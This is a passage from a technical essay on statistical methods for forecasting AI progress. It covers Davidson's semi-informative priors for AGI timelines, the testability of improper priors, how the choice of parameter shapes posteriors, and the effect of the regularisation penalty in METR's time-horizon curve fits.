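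At the central value, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the many years without AGI are poor evidence that it is far off. Within this framework, anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Years, researchers or compute

Switching from yearly to monthly trials only changes the unit. If the modeller fixes, say, the chance of success within the first century, the first monthly trial has a lower probability of success than the first yearly one, and the forecast stays the same. Counting trials in research effort is a bigger change because it alters which periods count as equally long.

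Davidson prefers to measure effort by the total number of researcher-years so far, and he counts each 1% increase in that total as one trial. He derives this from a standard economic model of research in which a 1% increase in cumulative effort always brings the same percentage improvement in technology. If each of these improvements has the same chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% increase in effort. He rejects treating every researcher-year as a trial because, with an exponentially growing workforce, the chance of AGI in the next year would be as high after a million years of failure as it was before.

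To find the new first-trial probability, he assumes that the calendar-year figures would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. He estimates from counts of published papers that AI research is growing at about 11% a year. Trials then arrive about 2.6 times as fast, as if 164 years of 4.3% growth had passed by 2020 and 41 more would pass by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 7.9%, which is less than a 2.6-fold increase because the number of past failed trials also rises 2.6-fold.

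Compute, the amount of calculation used to develop a system, is a third way to count trials. Each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used for any one AI system. On Davidson's figures, this amount grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. By 2036 it would grow by a little over three more if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and by a little over six if it cost $100 billion. Davidson also needs to convert compute into research. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or 5.5 doublings, while cumulative research roughly doubled. He therefore treats five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research, which gives a probability of 7% for the cheaper training run and 13% for the more expensive one.

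His central figure for compute is higher, at 15%, because he averages this result with three others based on biology. One of them uses a bounded scale-free prior for the compute that AGI requires. The range runs from 10²¹ operations, which he estimates is about what a human brain performs in two weeks, to 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in nervous systems over evolution. The prior assigns 20% to larger amounts and 4% to each factor of ten in the range. It gives 15% for AGI by 2036 with the cheaper training run and 29% with the more expensive one, the highest figures of the four methods. Lowering the upper end to 10³¹ would raise the 15% to 34%.

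Under a log-uniform prior, each factor of ten that researchers pass without success raises the chance of success in the next one, because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining factors, whereas in a gamma or beta model that chance falls. Davidson thinks a log-uniform prior is better for anyone confident that AGI will have arrived by the upper end of the range, because his own distributions have tails too long to express that belief.

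The next table gives his results for each trial definition. The low, central and high columns use first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 per calendar year, or their equivalents, with matching assumptions about the growth of research and compute.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
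| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine the definitions, Davidson gives each an initial weight of 30%, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and updates these weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More pessimistic inputs give 1% by 2036, and more optimistic ones give 18%.

### The possibility that it never happens

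Reserving some probability for "never" has a long history. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* recounts how the biologist Haldane modified Laplace's rule so that a universal law, such as "the sun always rises", could have a positive probability. His formula amounts to giving the law half of the prior mass and spreading the other half uniformly, as Laplace did.

Haldane's rule would make "never" 98.6% probable after 70 yearly trials without AGI. The uniform half of its prior makes early success very likely, so that half loses nearly all its weight after 70 failures. Davidson's lower first-trial probabilities avoid this. If "AGI is impossible" starts at 20% and the rest goes to a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises to only 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it rises to 67%, which Davidson takes as a reason against values that high. A point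 mass on "never" therefore needs to be paired with an informative prior. Otherwise, a short record of failure will look like strong evidence of impossibility.

### Does research resemble a series of identical trials?

A research programme builds on its own results, so it has almost no chance of succeeding in its first year, and that chance should grow as results accumulate. In Davidson's model, by contrast, the chance of success per trial is constant, and the estimate of that chance is highest at the start and falls with every failure.

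Davidson offers three replies. First, a modeller can start counting trials later, for instance in 1966, if AGI was out of reach in the first decade, though he admits that the real chance would rise smoothly instead of jumping. Second, a modeller can divide AGI into several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, and require all of them. The chance then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If the probability of AGI within the first century is held fixed, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Third, he argues that the trials are dispensable because the answer depends on the distribution they produce over the total effort that AGI requires. He expects other reasonable distributions with the same inputs to change the answer by less than a factor of two.

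The calculation with several achievements is the most persuasive of these, but it works only because the modeller does not know how many achievements are still missing. Nothing in the model rules out that, after 64 years, only one may be left. In Davidson's appendix, applying Laplace's prior to each missing achievement gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. Someone who has looked at the field and formed a view on what is missing can therefore end up far above or below Davidson's figures. The objection has force mainly against forecasters who know more than the fact that AGI has not arrived.

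### Evidence outside the framework

Davidson left that further knowledge out on purpose. He imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and hears once a year how much research and compute went into AI, and whether AGI exists. This person doesn't learn what AI systems can do, how their abilities compare with human ones, how far along the field might be, or what AI researchers think. Davidson acknowledges that using biological estimates of compute stretches this rule. He presents the result as a starting point to update with other evidence, and he expected its near-term probabilities to be too high because the systems of the time were plainly not close to AGI.

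For readers who could already rule out AGI in the next few years, Davidson calculated how his estimate would change if AGI had not arrived by 2025. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 drops from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of the drop comes from the shorter window, since cutting it from 16 years to 11 would alone reduce 8% to about 5.5%.

METR's measurements support the premise of that calculation. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over five hours, so it was well short of being able to do virtually any cognitive task. But Davidson's framework does not account for the steep growth in time horizons that METR also measured. It counts a year of rapid progress without AGI as one more failed calendar-year trial, the same as a year of stagnation.

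Davidson anticipated the problem in general terms. He thought his method would be of little use where people can measure both how far away a goal is and how fast they are approaching it, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Time horizons measure the speed of progress in one kind of work, but not the distance to AGI, because nobody has established what horizon, if any, would amount to AGI.

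## Do improper priors make a forecasting model untestable?

Davidson rejected using Laplace's rule to forecast AGI because it implied that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of success in their first year. He could make this objection because the rule uses a proper prior, which, combined with a likelihood, gives a probability to every possible outcome before anyone has seen the data. An improper prior does not, so critics can argue that a model containing one is untestable.

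1. Without probabilities for possible data, no observation can count as surprising.
2. The marginal likelihood contains an arbitrary constant, so the Bayes factor between the model and a rival has no definite value.
3. A proper but very wide prior doesn't solve the problem, because its width then decides the comparison.

The problem arises when forecasters of AI progress compare exponential with accelerating growth. Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, considers it unreasonable to put more than about 5% probability on a curve with a rising growth rate when fitting METR's time horizons. A forecaster from the AI Futures Project replied that the data hardly distinguish the two curves. The group originally gave them equal weight, mainly for conceptual reasons. Data can settle such a disagreement only if each side's model predicts what the data should look like.

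### Surprise needs a prediction

Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, divided a Bayesian model into two parts with different jobs:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) · p(y)

The modeller uses the first factor, the posterior, to estimate θ, and the second, the prior predictive distribution, to criticise the model. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, put criticism first. The modeller calculates the probability, under the model, of data at least as improbable as those observed. If this probability is very small, the posterior describes the parameters of a model that is probably irrelevant.

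The forecaster who expected one doubling a year can run this check. Their prior for the growth rate had a mean of 0.69 log units a year and a standard deviation of 0.5, and METR's estimate has a standard error of 0.20. Before seeing the data, they should expect an estimate around 0.69, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54. The actual estimate, 1.93, is 2.3 standard deviations away, and a miss at least that large had a probability of about 2%. This is a reason to doubt the prior before averaging it with the data. A constant density over all growth rates can't be checked this way, because it makes an estimate of 1.93 no more surprising than one of 0 or 193.

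Bailey and Box accept this consequence for a normal distribution with vague priors, where the checks on the mean and the variance "cannot be formally made". The modeller can still check the residuals, because standardised residuals have the same distribution for every mean and variance. In their example, a laboratory's measurements may drift with temperature, and the modeller can test for the drift without any prior information about the average measurement.

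A bend in a growth trend is the same kind of pattern, with squared time in place of temperature. If growth is exponential, then for eleven models with normal errors of equal variance, the estimated bend divided by its estimated standard error follows a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. This ratio has a 5% chance of being more than 2.3 from zero, whatever prior the modeller chose for the level, slope and scatter of the line. The first part of the charge is therefore wrong about the claim that growth is exponential at some unknown rate, but right about an improper prior on the acceleration itself, which makes every size of bend equally unsurprising.

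The result can be stranger when the data are successes and failures. Suppose an AI agent attempts a task eight times, and the modeller puts a constant density on the logarithm of the odds of success. Treated as the limit of ever wider proper priors, this prior gives a probability of one half to eight failures and one half to eight successes. The statistician Philip Dawid objected that any record containing both successes and failures would then discredit the model and prior together. Bailey and Box reply that the posterior does not exist for either of the two outcomes that receive all the probability. This explains the odd prediction, but it also means that the prior predicts only records from which the modeller could not estimate anything.

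### The arbitrary constant

To compare two models, a Bayesian multiplies the prior odds between them by the Bayes factor. Each marginal likelihood in that ratio is an average of the likelihood over the prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) π(θ) dθ

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, explain why an improper prior makes the Bayes factor between two models arbitrary. A proper density must integrate to one, which fixes its scale, but an improper density has no fixed scale, so π(θ) and 1,000·π(θ) express the same prior. Within one model, the factor of 1,000 cancels when the modeller normalizes the posterior, but it remains in the Bayes factor.

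If acceleration is measured in units of its standard error, an estimate of 2 has a density of 0.054 under the exponential model, which has no acceleration. An accelerating model with a constant prior density c has a marginal likelihood of c, so the Bayes factor in favour of no acceleration is 0.054/c. With c = 1 the data favour acceleration by 18.5 to 1, and with c = 0.001 they favour no acceleration by 54 to 1. In both cases, the accelerating model's posterior for acceleration is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.

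The scale-free prior is worse for model comparison because its infinite mass near zero makes the marginal likelihood infinite, whatever constant multiplies the density. Formally, the Bayes factor in favor of the accelerating model would be infinite even if every observation lay exactly on a straight line.

### A very wide prior

The obvious repair is a proper prior so wide that it hardly affects the posterior. Suppose the acceleration has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ standard errors, and the estimate is z standard errors from zero. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives a formula for the Bayes factor that becomes, in this notation,

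B = √(1 + τ²) · exp(−z²τ² / (2(1 + τ²)))

Values above 1 favour no acceleration. The table applies the formula to z = 2, and the third column assumes that both models had equal prior probability.

| Prior width τ | Bayes factor for no acceleration | Probability of no acceleration | Posterior for x in the accelerating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 34% | 1.00 ± 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 58% | 1.98 ± 1.00 |
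| 100 | 13.5 | 93% | 2.00 ± 1.00 |

Between the last two rows, the posterior for x hardly changes, but the Bayes factor rises almost tenfold. If acceleration has a prior probability of 50%, its posterior probability is 66% with the narrowest prior and 7% with the widest, which is close to Hilton's limit. This seemingly technical choice can therefore account for most of a disagreement like the one between Hilton and the AI Futures Project. The Bayes factor goes to infinity as τ does, whatever the estimate. When τ is 100, even an estimate three standard errors from zero gives slightly better than even odds for no acceleration.

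Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley, who first framed it in terms of sample size. In Robert's account of Lindley's example, 16,818 observations give an estimate 1.96 standard errors from the hypothesised value. A conventional test rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level, but a Bayesian who started at even odds ends up 95% sure that it is true.

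Robert does not find the version with a widening prior paradoxical. As the prior widens, its mass near any value that fits the data shrinks towards zero, so the model should lose the comparison. In METR's series, the standard error of the change in growth rate since 2023 is about 1.4 log units a year, so a τ of 100 gives that change a prior standard deviation of 140 log units a year. In a typical draw from this prior, the yearly growth factor rises or falls by tens of orders of magnitude. An estimate within two standard errors of zero has a probability of only 1.6% under this prior, compared with 95% under exponential growth.

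Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, object instead that details with almost no effect on the conclusions within a model can have huge effects on comparisons between models. They call the paradox "a problem without a solution" and prefer not to calculate probabilities of models. Robert's argument is convincing when a prior states what the modeller actually believes, but most very wide priors are chosen for convenience, and the Bayes factor then tests a belief that nobody holds.

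Narrowing the prior strengthens the evidence for acceleration only up to a point. When the estimate is two standard errors from zero, a normal prior centred on zero gives at most 2.2 to 1 in favour of acceleration, at a width of τ = 1.7. No prior of any shape can give more than 7.4 to 1, which requires putting all its mass exactly on the estimate.

A scale-free prior with a cut-off at each end is also proper, and its Bayes factor depends on which end the modeller moves. If the prior runs from 0.01 to 10 standard errors, the same estimate favours acceleration by 2.2 to 1. Lowering the bottom limit to 0.00000001 reduces this to 1.4 to 1. The Bayes factor moves towards 1 because the prior puts more of its probability on accelerations too small for any data to distinguish from zero. If the bottom limit stays at 0.01 and the top one rises to a million, the data favour no acceleration by 1.2 to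 1. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) makes the same general point about these priors, that the Bayes factor may stay finite as the range grows without end, depending on how the modeller widens it.

### Priors that cancel

Defenders of improper priors can answer the second part of the charge whenever the parameter appears in both models. Exponential and accelerating growth both have a level a and a slope g. If both models give these the same improper prior, its constant multiplies both marginal likelihoods and cancels in the ratio. The worked example relies on this cancellation. It gives a and g constant densities, so both parameters drop out, leaving only the estimated bend and its standard error.

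Jeffreys used improper priors in his tests. Robert and colleagues note that he does not clearly identify the infinite mass or the missing constant as potential problems in his book. In his test of whether a normal mean is zero, he observed that a single measurement gives a Bayes factor of exactly 1 if the prior on the mean is symmetric. This is sensible because one measurement cannot distinguish a non-zero mean from a large spread.

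The reply uses up no data, but the shared parameter must mean the same thing in both models. If the modeller measures the bend from the middle of the series, g is the average growth rate in both, but if the modeller measures it from the first observation, g in the accelerating model is the initial growth rate. Because these two versions of g differ only by a shift, a constant density for g gives the same Bayes factor either way, while a density proportional to 1/g does not.

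The reply also doesn't justify an improper prior on the acceleration parameter or a singularity date, which only one of the models contains. So a modeller can defend an improper prior on the speed of progress and still need a proper one for the parameter in dispute.

### Using some of the data to train the prior

Another approach is to use part of the data to make the prior proper and run the comparison on the rest. The modeller starts with an improper prior, updates it on a small training set, and uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the remaining observations. The unknown constant multiplies both the marginal likelihood of the full data and that of the training set, so it cancels when the modeller divides the first by the second.

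*Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) names two versions of this idea. James Berger and Luis Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor (1996) uses training sets that are as small as possible and averages the results over many of them. Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor (1995) uses the likelihood of the whole data set, raised to a small power f, as the training information, so the modeller doesn't have to choose particular observations.

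With a dozen observations, the choice of training set has a large effect. Suppose eleven evenly spaced models have errors of known size, and the bend estimated from the whole series is two standard errors above zero. The accelerating curve has three parameters, so three observations are enough for training. The next table assumes that the training observations show the same bend as the whole series.

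| Training information | Bayes factor for no acceleration |
|---|---|
| The first three models | 4.9 |
| The first, sixth and last models | 0.51 |
| A fraction f = 3/11 of the whole likelihood | 0.45 |

Three neighbouring models provide very little information about a bend. Training on the first three gives a prior 36 times as wide as the standard error from the full series, so the Jeffreys–Lindley effect returns. Three models spread over the whole period give a much narrower prior and reverse the conclusion. The intrinsic method would average over all 165 possible sets of three, most of which use later models to set a prior for predicting earlier ones. The fractional method also mixes early and late information. Only the first row keeps the observations in the order they arrived, which matters for a forecast, but it also provides the least information about acceleration.

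Dawid and Musio call such methods "contorted" and point out that many do not even reproduce the main behaviour of an ordinary Bayes factor in large samples. The approach cannot be used with a scale-free prior on acceleration that has no cut-off, because no training set makes the posterior proper.

### A score that ignores the constant

The logarithm of a Bayes factor is a difference between two prediction scores, since each model's score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the data. Dawid and Musio replace this with a score that does not depend on the height of the density. They mainly use one due to Aapo Hyvärinen, which for a single observation y and predictive density p is

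H(y, p) = 2 · (d²/dy²) log p(y) + ((d/dy) log p(y))²

Lower scores are better. Multiplying p by a constant c adds log c to log p, and differentiation removes log c. For a normal prediction with mean m and variance v, the score is ((y − m)² − 2v)/v². This approaches zero as v grows, so an extremely vague prediction gets almost no credit but also no unlimited penalty.

*Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (Shao, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference in a small example using normal data with an unknown mean. As the prior on the mean widens, the logarithmic score gets worse without limit, so virtually any other model would eventually score better. The Hyvärinen score approaches a finite value, which also serves as the score for a constant prior density.

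The modeller can apply the score to all the data at once or to one observation at a time. For straight lines and curves with errors of known size, Dawid and Musio find that scoring all the data at once is equivalent to using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. This method selects the accelerating model whenever the estimated bend is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. If growth is exactly exponential, it still selects the accelerating model 16% of the time, however long the series is.

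The second method predicts each observation from the earlier ones and adds up the scores. It does eventually select the simpler model when both are correct, and it suits a forecast because it follows the order of the data. But it can't score the first few observations, one for each parameter in the model. The accelerating curve has three parameters, so only eight of the eleven observations can be scored. The expected advantage of the simpler model also grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so going from 11 observations to 110 would roughly double it.

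The accelerating curve becomes exponential when its bend is zero, so if growth is exponential, both models are correct. Shao and colleagues' main theorem does not cover this case. They also find that computer estimates of the Hyvärinen score tend to be noisier than estimates of the marginal likelihood.

The modeller also has to make new choices, including the scale of the data and the scoring rule. Scoring the horizon in minutes can rank the models differently from scoring its logarithm, whereas comparing marginal likelihoods gives the same result on either scale. In *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"* (2015), Dawid and Musio agree that many other scores would remove the constant equally well. The comment on their paper raises the questions of how large a difference in scores has to be before one model is truly better, and whether the difference indicates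 anything about the probability of a model. A Bayes factor gives a direct answer to both.

The derivatives in the formula do not exist for METR's original observations, which are successes and failures. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) extends the approach to such data with a different family of scores. Every version requires a proper posterior, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) states for the Hyvärinen score, so a scale-free prior on acceleration still needs its cut-off.

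### Checking the fitted model

Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as a testable assumption, like any other part of a model. Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The modeller draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new data set from each draw, and checks whether the real data resemble the simulated ones. In their work on American elections, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the fitted model against survey data showed that this was wrong, and a model with a separate effect for each state showed a larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states. They found the fault without calculating the probability of either model.

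The check works well for exponential growth. With constant prior densities for the level and slope and errors of known size, the bends in the simulated data sets are centred on zero. Only 4.6% of these bends are at least two standard errors from zero, so an observed bend of that size is a reason to doubt the straight line.

The same check can never fail for the accelerating model with a constant prior density on the bend. The posterior centres on whatever bend is observed, so half the simulated bends always lie above it. A posterior predictive check can expose a bad prior, as Gelman and Shalizi say, but only if the prior favours some values over others.

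Even then, the check is lenient because it uses the data twice. Suppose the prior on the bend has a width of one standard error and the estimate is five standard errors above zero. Under the prior predictive distribution, an estimate at least that high has a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Under the posterior predictive distribution, the probability is about 1 in 50, because fitting has moved the posterior towards the data. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a dispute over whether these checks have too little power. Gelman (2014) describes a related complaint, that the p-values are not uniformly distributed when the model is correct. He considers this a feature, because he uses the checks to explore how a model fails and does not need them to reject it at a fixed rate.

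Gelman and Shalizi would build a larger model that contains both models rather than choose between them. For growth, this means always including the bend and reporting its posterior. The arbitrary constant then no longer matters, but the prior on the bend still does, because a series as short as METR's constrains the bend only weakly.

### Predicting data the model has not seen

A model with an improper prior can also make ordinary forecasts once enough observations have made its posterior proper. The modeller can fit it to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Modellers commonly leave out one observation at a time. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) warn in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* that this is too optimistic for a time series, because later observations help to predict earlier ones. *Leave-group-out cross-validation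 for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes leaving out single observations from a time series as a test of interpolation.

Bürkner and colleagues recommend leaving out the future instead. The modeller fits the model to the earliest observations, predicts the next one or the next few, and repeats this with more observations included in the fit. The score is the sum of the log predictive densities at the observed values. The first fit needs a minimum number of observations. If that minimum is ten, a series of eleven provides only one test. In their simulations, Bürkner and colleagues used series of 200 observations and made the first prediction after 25. *Quantifying the Bayesian Evidence for a Planet in Radial Velocity Data* (2018) requires at least 20 measurements in each training set.

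The result of comparing straight and bending trends depends heavily on the type of test. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's prediction for eleven evenly spaced observations, as a multiple of the scatter around the trend. Both models have constant prior densities for all their parameters, and the size of the scatter is known.

| Prediction | Straight line | Line with a bend |
|---|---|---|
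| The sixth observation from the other ten | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| The eleventh from the first ten | 1.21 | 1.54 |
| The eleventh from the first six | 2.1 | 9.0 |

Leaving out the sixth observation hardly distinguishes the models, since both only interpolate between its neighbors. Predicting five steps ahead is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but the accelerating model is then so uncertain that almost any outcome fits it. Suppose the true bend equals two standard errors of the full-series estimate. The accelerating model would give the eleventh observation a density only about 6% higher, on average, than the straight line would, so a single test of this kind would barely favor it even though the straight line is wrong.

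A proper prior on the bend would narrow the accelerating model's prediction and make it easier to contradict. Held-out prediction can test such a prior, but with so few observations, new data would improve the test more than a better scoring rule would.

### Which claims remain testable

The claim that growth is exponential at some unknown rate is testable with improper priors on the level and slope, because a clear bend in the trend would count against it. Any dated forecast from a proper posterior, such as a range for the next model's time horizon, is also testable. An improper prior on the amount of acceleration makes the claim that growth is accelerating untestable, because the claim then fits every bend equally well. The modeller can make it testable by specifying which accelerations are plausible, but the test then assesses that choice as much as the claim that growth is accelerating.

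A longer series would reduce the influence of a proper prior's width. If the bend in the example is real and new models keep arriving at the same pace, doubling the series to 22 models would move the estimate from two standard errors above zero to about 11.5. The prior that was 100 standard errors wide would then give a Bayes factor of about 10⁻²⁶ for no acceleration, down from 13.5. With an improper prior on the bend, the Bayes factor would still have no definite value.

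## How do units and the choice of parameter change the posterior?

The choice of parameter matters because a prior that is uniform over growth rates is not uniform over doubling times. When data are scarce, this choice can change a forecast as much as the evidence does. Modellers can make it by accident, because statistical software applies its default priors to whatever numbers they enter.

A forecaster may be sure that AI time horizons double every 3 to 12 months and have no reason to favour any part of that range. To turn this belief into a prior, the forecaster still has to decide whether to spread the probability evenly over doubling times, growth rates or something else.

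### Converting a prior and restating it

If θ and φ are two ways of writing the same quantity, their densities satisfy

p(φ) = p(θ)·|dθ/dφ|

The last factor is the Jacobian. It corrects for how much a small interval of φ stretches or shrinks when converted to θ, so each interval keeps its probability.

Changing only the unit of a parameter leaves the posterior the same, provided the prior is converted too. A uniform prior on doubling time between 3 and 12 months has a density of 1/9 per month, which becomes 1/274 per day between 91 and 365 days. The prior probability of a doubling time below six months is one third in either unit. Results can be converted in the same way. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a reader first gave the slope of AI systems' average score against task length per factor of e, then restated it per doubling. On the largest of METR's task sets, the score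 falls by 0.077 per doubling of task length, or 0.111 per factor of e.

Growth rates are different because the conversion to doubling time, T = ln 2 / g, is nonlinear. The Jacobian is ln 2 / g², so a constant density for the doubling time becomes a density proportional to 1/g² for the growth rate. A forecaster who instead gives g a constant density is also using a "flat" prior, but one that assigns different probabilities. Laplace's rule gave different results for yearly and ten-yearly trials for the same reason.

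### Four flat priors on one range

A doubling time of 3 to 12 months is the same as one to four doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 2 to 16 a year. The four priors in the table all stay within this range. The fourth column compares each prior's density per month of doubling time at 3 and 12 months.

| Constant density in | Median doubling time | Probability of less than 6 months | Density at 3 months relative to 12 months | Growth over three years at the median |
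|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.5 months | 33% | 1 | 28 times |
| Logarithm of the doubling time (log-uniform) | 6.0 months | 50% | 4 | 64 times |
| Growth rate | 4.8 months | 67% | 16 | 181 times |
| Annual growth factor | 3.8 months | 86% | 128 | 729 times |

In the last row, the midpoint between factors of 2 and 16 is 9, and ninefold growth each year for three years gives a factor of 729. The highest three-year figure is 26 times the lowest, even though the forecasters have the same evidence and agree on which growth rates are possible.

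Widening the bounds moves the four medians further apart, even though wider bounds look more cautious. If the forecaster allows values from 1 to 60 months, the medians become 30.5, 7.7, 2.0 and 1.1 months.

Choosing a scale-free prior still leaves open which parameter to apply it to. A log-uniform prior on the doubling time is also log-uniform in the growth rate, but a log-uniform prior on the annual growth factor is uniform in the growth rate, which gives a median doubling time of 4.8 months instead of 6. Jaynes's argument gives a reason to prefer the log-uniform prior on the doubling time or growth rate, because changing the unit of time multiplies either one by a constant, as the argument requires. The same change raises a growth factor to a power; for example, a monthly factor is the twelfth root of an annual one.

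A modeller who has settled on one prior can still report it misleadingly, because its mean and peak depend on the choice of parameter. Under the log-uniform prior, the mean doubling time is 6.5 months, but the mean growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months. The density is highest at 3 months when plotted against doubling time and at 12 months when plotted against growth rate. Medians and percentiles avoid this problem because they convert directly from one parameter to another.

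### How quickly data remove the difference

The third column below combines each of the four priors with the estimate from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a growth rate of 1.93 log units a year with a standard error of about 0.20.

The fourth column lets the growth rate change during the series and gives the doubling time at the end, where a forecast starts. The change in growth rate has a standard error of about 1.4 log units a year. Half of that change falls after the midpoint, so the rate at the end has a standard error of about 0.73. The calculation uses constant densities for the level and the average slope. It also assumes that the series shows no bend, so the best estimate of the final rate is still 1.93.

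| Constant density in | Prior median | Posterior median, constant growth rate | Posterior median at the end of the series, changing growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.5 months | 4.4 months | 5.9 months |
| Logarithm of the doubling time | 6.0 months | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Growth rate | 4.8 months | 4.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Annual growth factor | 3.8 months | 4.2 months | 3.9 months |

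With a constant growth rate, data from eleven AI systems bring the four forecasters' doubling times within about six days of each other, and their three-year growth factors range from about 290 to 370. When the growth rate can change, the same data leave the doubling times two months apart. If the final rate held for three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 67 according to one forecaster and 640 according to another.

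A smooth prior shifts an estimate by roughly the squared standard error times the slope of the log prior. For a constant density in the doubling time, that slope is −2/g, where g is the growth rate. With a squared standard error of 0.04 and a growth rate of 1.93, the prior lowers the growth rate by 2 × 0.04 / 1.93, or about 0.04 log units a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about three days. The squared standard error of the final growth rate is 13 times larger.

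If the series doubled to 22 systems at the same pace, the standard error of the final rate would drop to about 0.27. The four priors would then put the final doubling time between 127 and 137 days, a range almost as narrow as the one they now give for the constant slope.

### A default width in a new unit

Units matter when a modeller carries over a number without converting it. Suppose the modeller gives every coefficient a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If release dates are in years, the slope's prior has a standard deviation of one log unit a year, and it moves METR's doubling time from 131 days to 136. If the dates are in months, the standard deviation is equivalent to 12 log units a year, and the prior has no visible effect.

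Acceleration is measured per unit of time squared, so switching from years to months while keeping the same numbers in the prior widens it 144-fold. In METR's series, the yearly change in the growth rate has a standard error of about 0.52. If the estimate is two standard errors above zero, the Bayes factor is 2.2 to 1 in favour of acceleration when time is in years, but 38 to 1 against it when time is in months.

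In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss left the choice of priors to AI coding tools and found the result reasonable. The model uses release dates in years relative to September 2024. Anyone who reused it with dates in months would have to divide the prior width by 12 for a slope and by 144 for a quadratic term. It is safer to state the width in words first, such as the largest yearly change in the growth rate that would not be surprising, and then convert it to the data's units.

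### METR's penalty on steep curves

The penalty on β² in METR's curve fits was a prior whose strength depended on a unit in this way. Until a correction that METR dates to 3 March 2026, the code chose the horizon h and steepness β of each AI system by maximising, up to a constant factor,

C · Σ w·[S·log p + (1 − S)·log(1 − p)] − β²

with C = 10. Here S is the share of the system's attempts at a task that succeeded and p is the success probability that the curve assigns to that task. The weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, which stops a large family of similar tasks from dominating the fit. The sum is a weighted log-likelihood, and β² is the penalty.

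The penalty acts as a normal prior because the logarithm of a normal density centred on zero is −β²/(2v) plus a constant, where v is the variance. A smaller C means a narrower prior. Centring the prior on zero is not neutral, because a slope of zero would mean that the system's chance of success doesn't depend on task length, which contradicts the premise of a time horizon.

The width of this prior depends on the scale of the weights as well as on C. Taken literally, the formula with C = 10 implies a variance of C/2 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. Since the weights add up to at least 80, a prior this wide would move slopes near 0.5 by well under 1%. But METR found that removing the penalty cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, so the code probably scaled the weights down to a much smaller total, which would give the penalty far more influence than C = 10 suggests.

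The penalty made each curve's β smaller and its fit somewhat worse, and the effect on the horizon depended on which point of the curve the system's results fixed. Suppose a strong system's results fix its curve at 70% success on two-hour tasks, and a weak system's fix its curve at 30% success on ten-minute tasks. The table shows the effect of lowering β from 0.44 to 0.40, with task length in base-2 logarithms.

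| Horizon | β = 0.44 | β = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong system, 50% success | 7.6 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Strong system, 80% success | 51 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Weak system, 50% success | 2.6 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Weak system, 80% success | 18 seconds | 13 seconds |

Flattening the strong system's curve moves its 50% crossing to the right because the curve is still above 50% at the fixed point, while the weak system's crossing moves to the left because its curve is already below 50% there. Real curves do not turn around a single point, but METR reports the same pattern. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. It also affected the 80% horizons of earlier systems more than those of recent ones, which is consistent with the table.

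An earlier robustness test by Kwa and colleagues did not expose the problem. They varied the regularisation parameter, which sets the strength of the penalty, between 0.01 and 0.2, and the trend hardly changed, as one would expect when the trend is this steep. The horizons they estimated grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300. Even if the penalty had lowered the first by 20% and raised the last by 25%, it would have accounted for only about 5% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The test supported the doubling time, as intended, but provided little evidence about the horizon of any one system.

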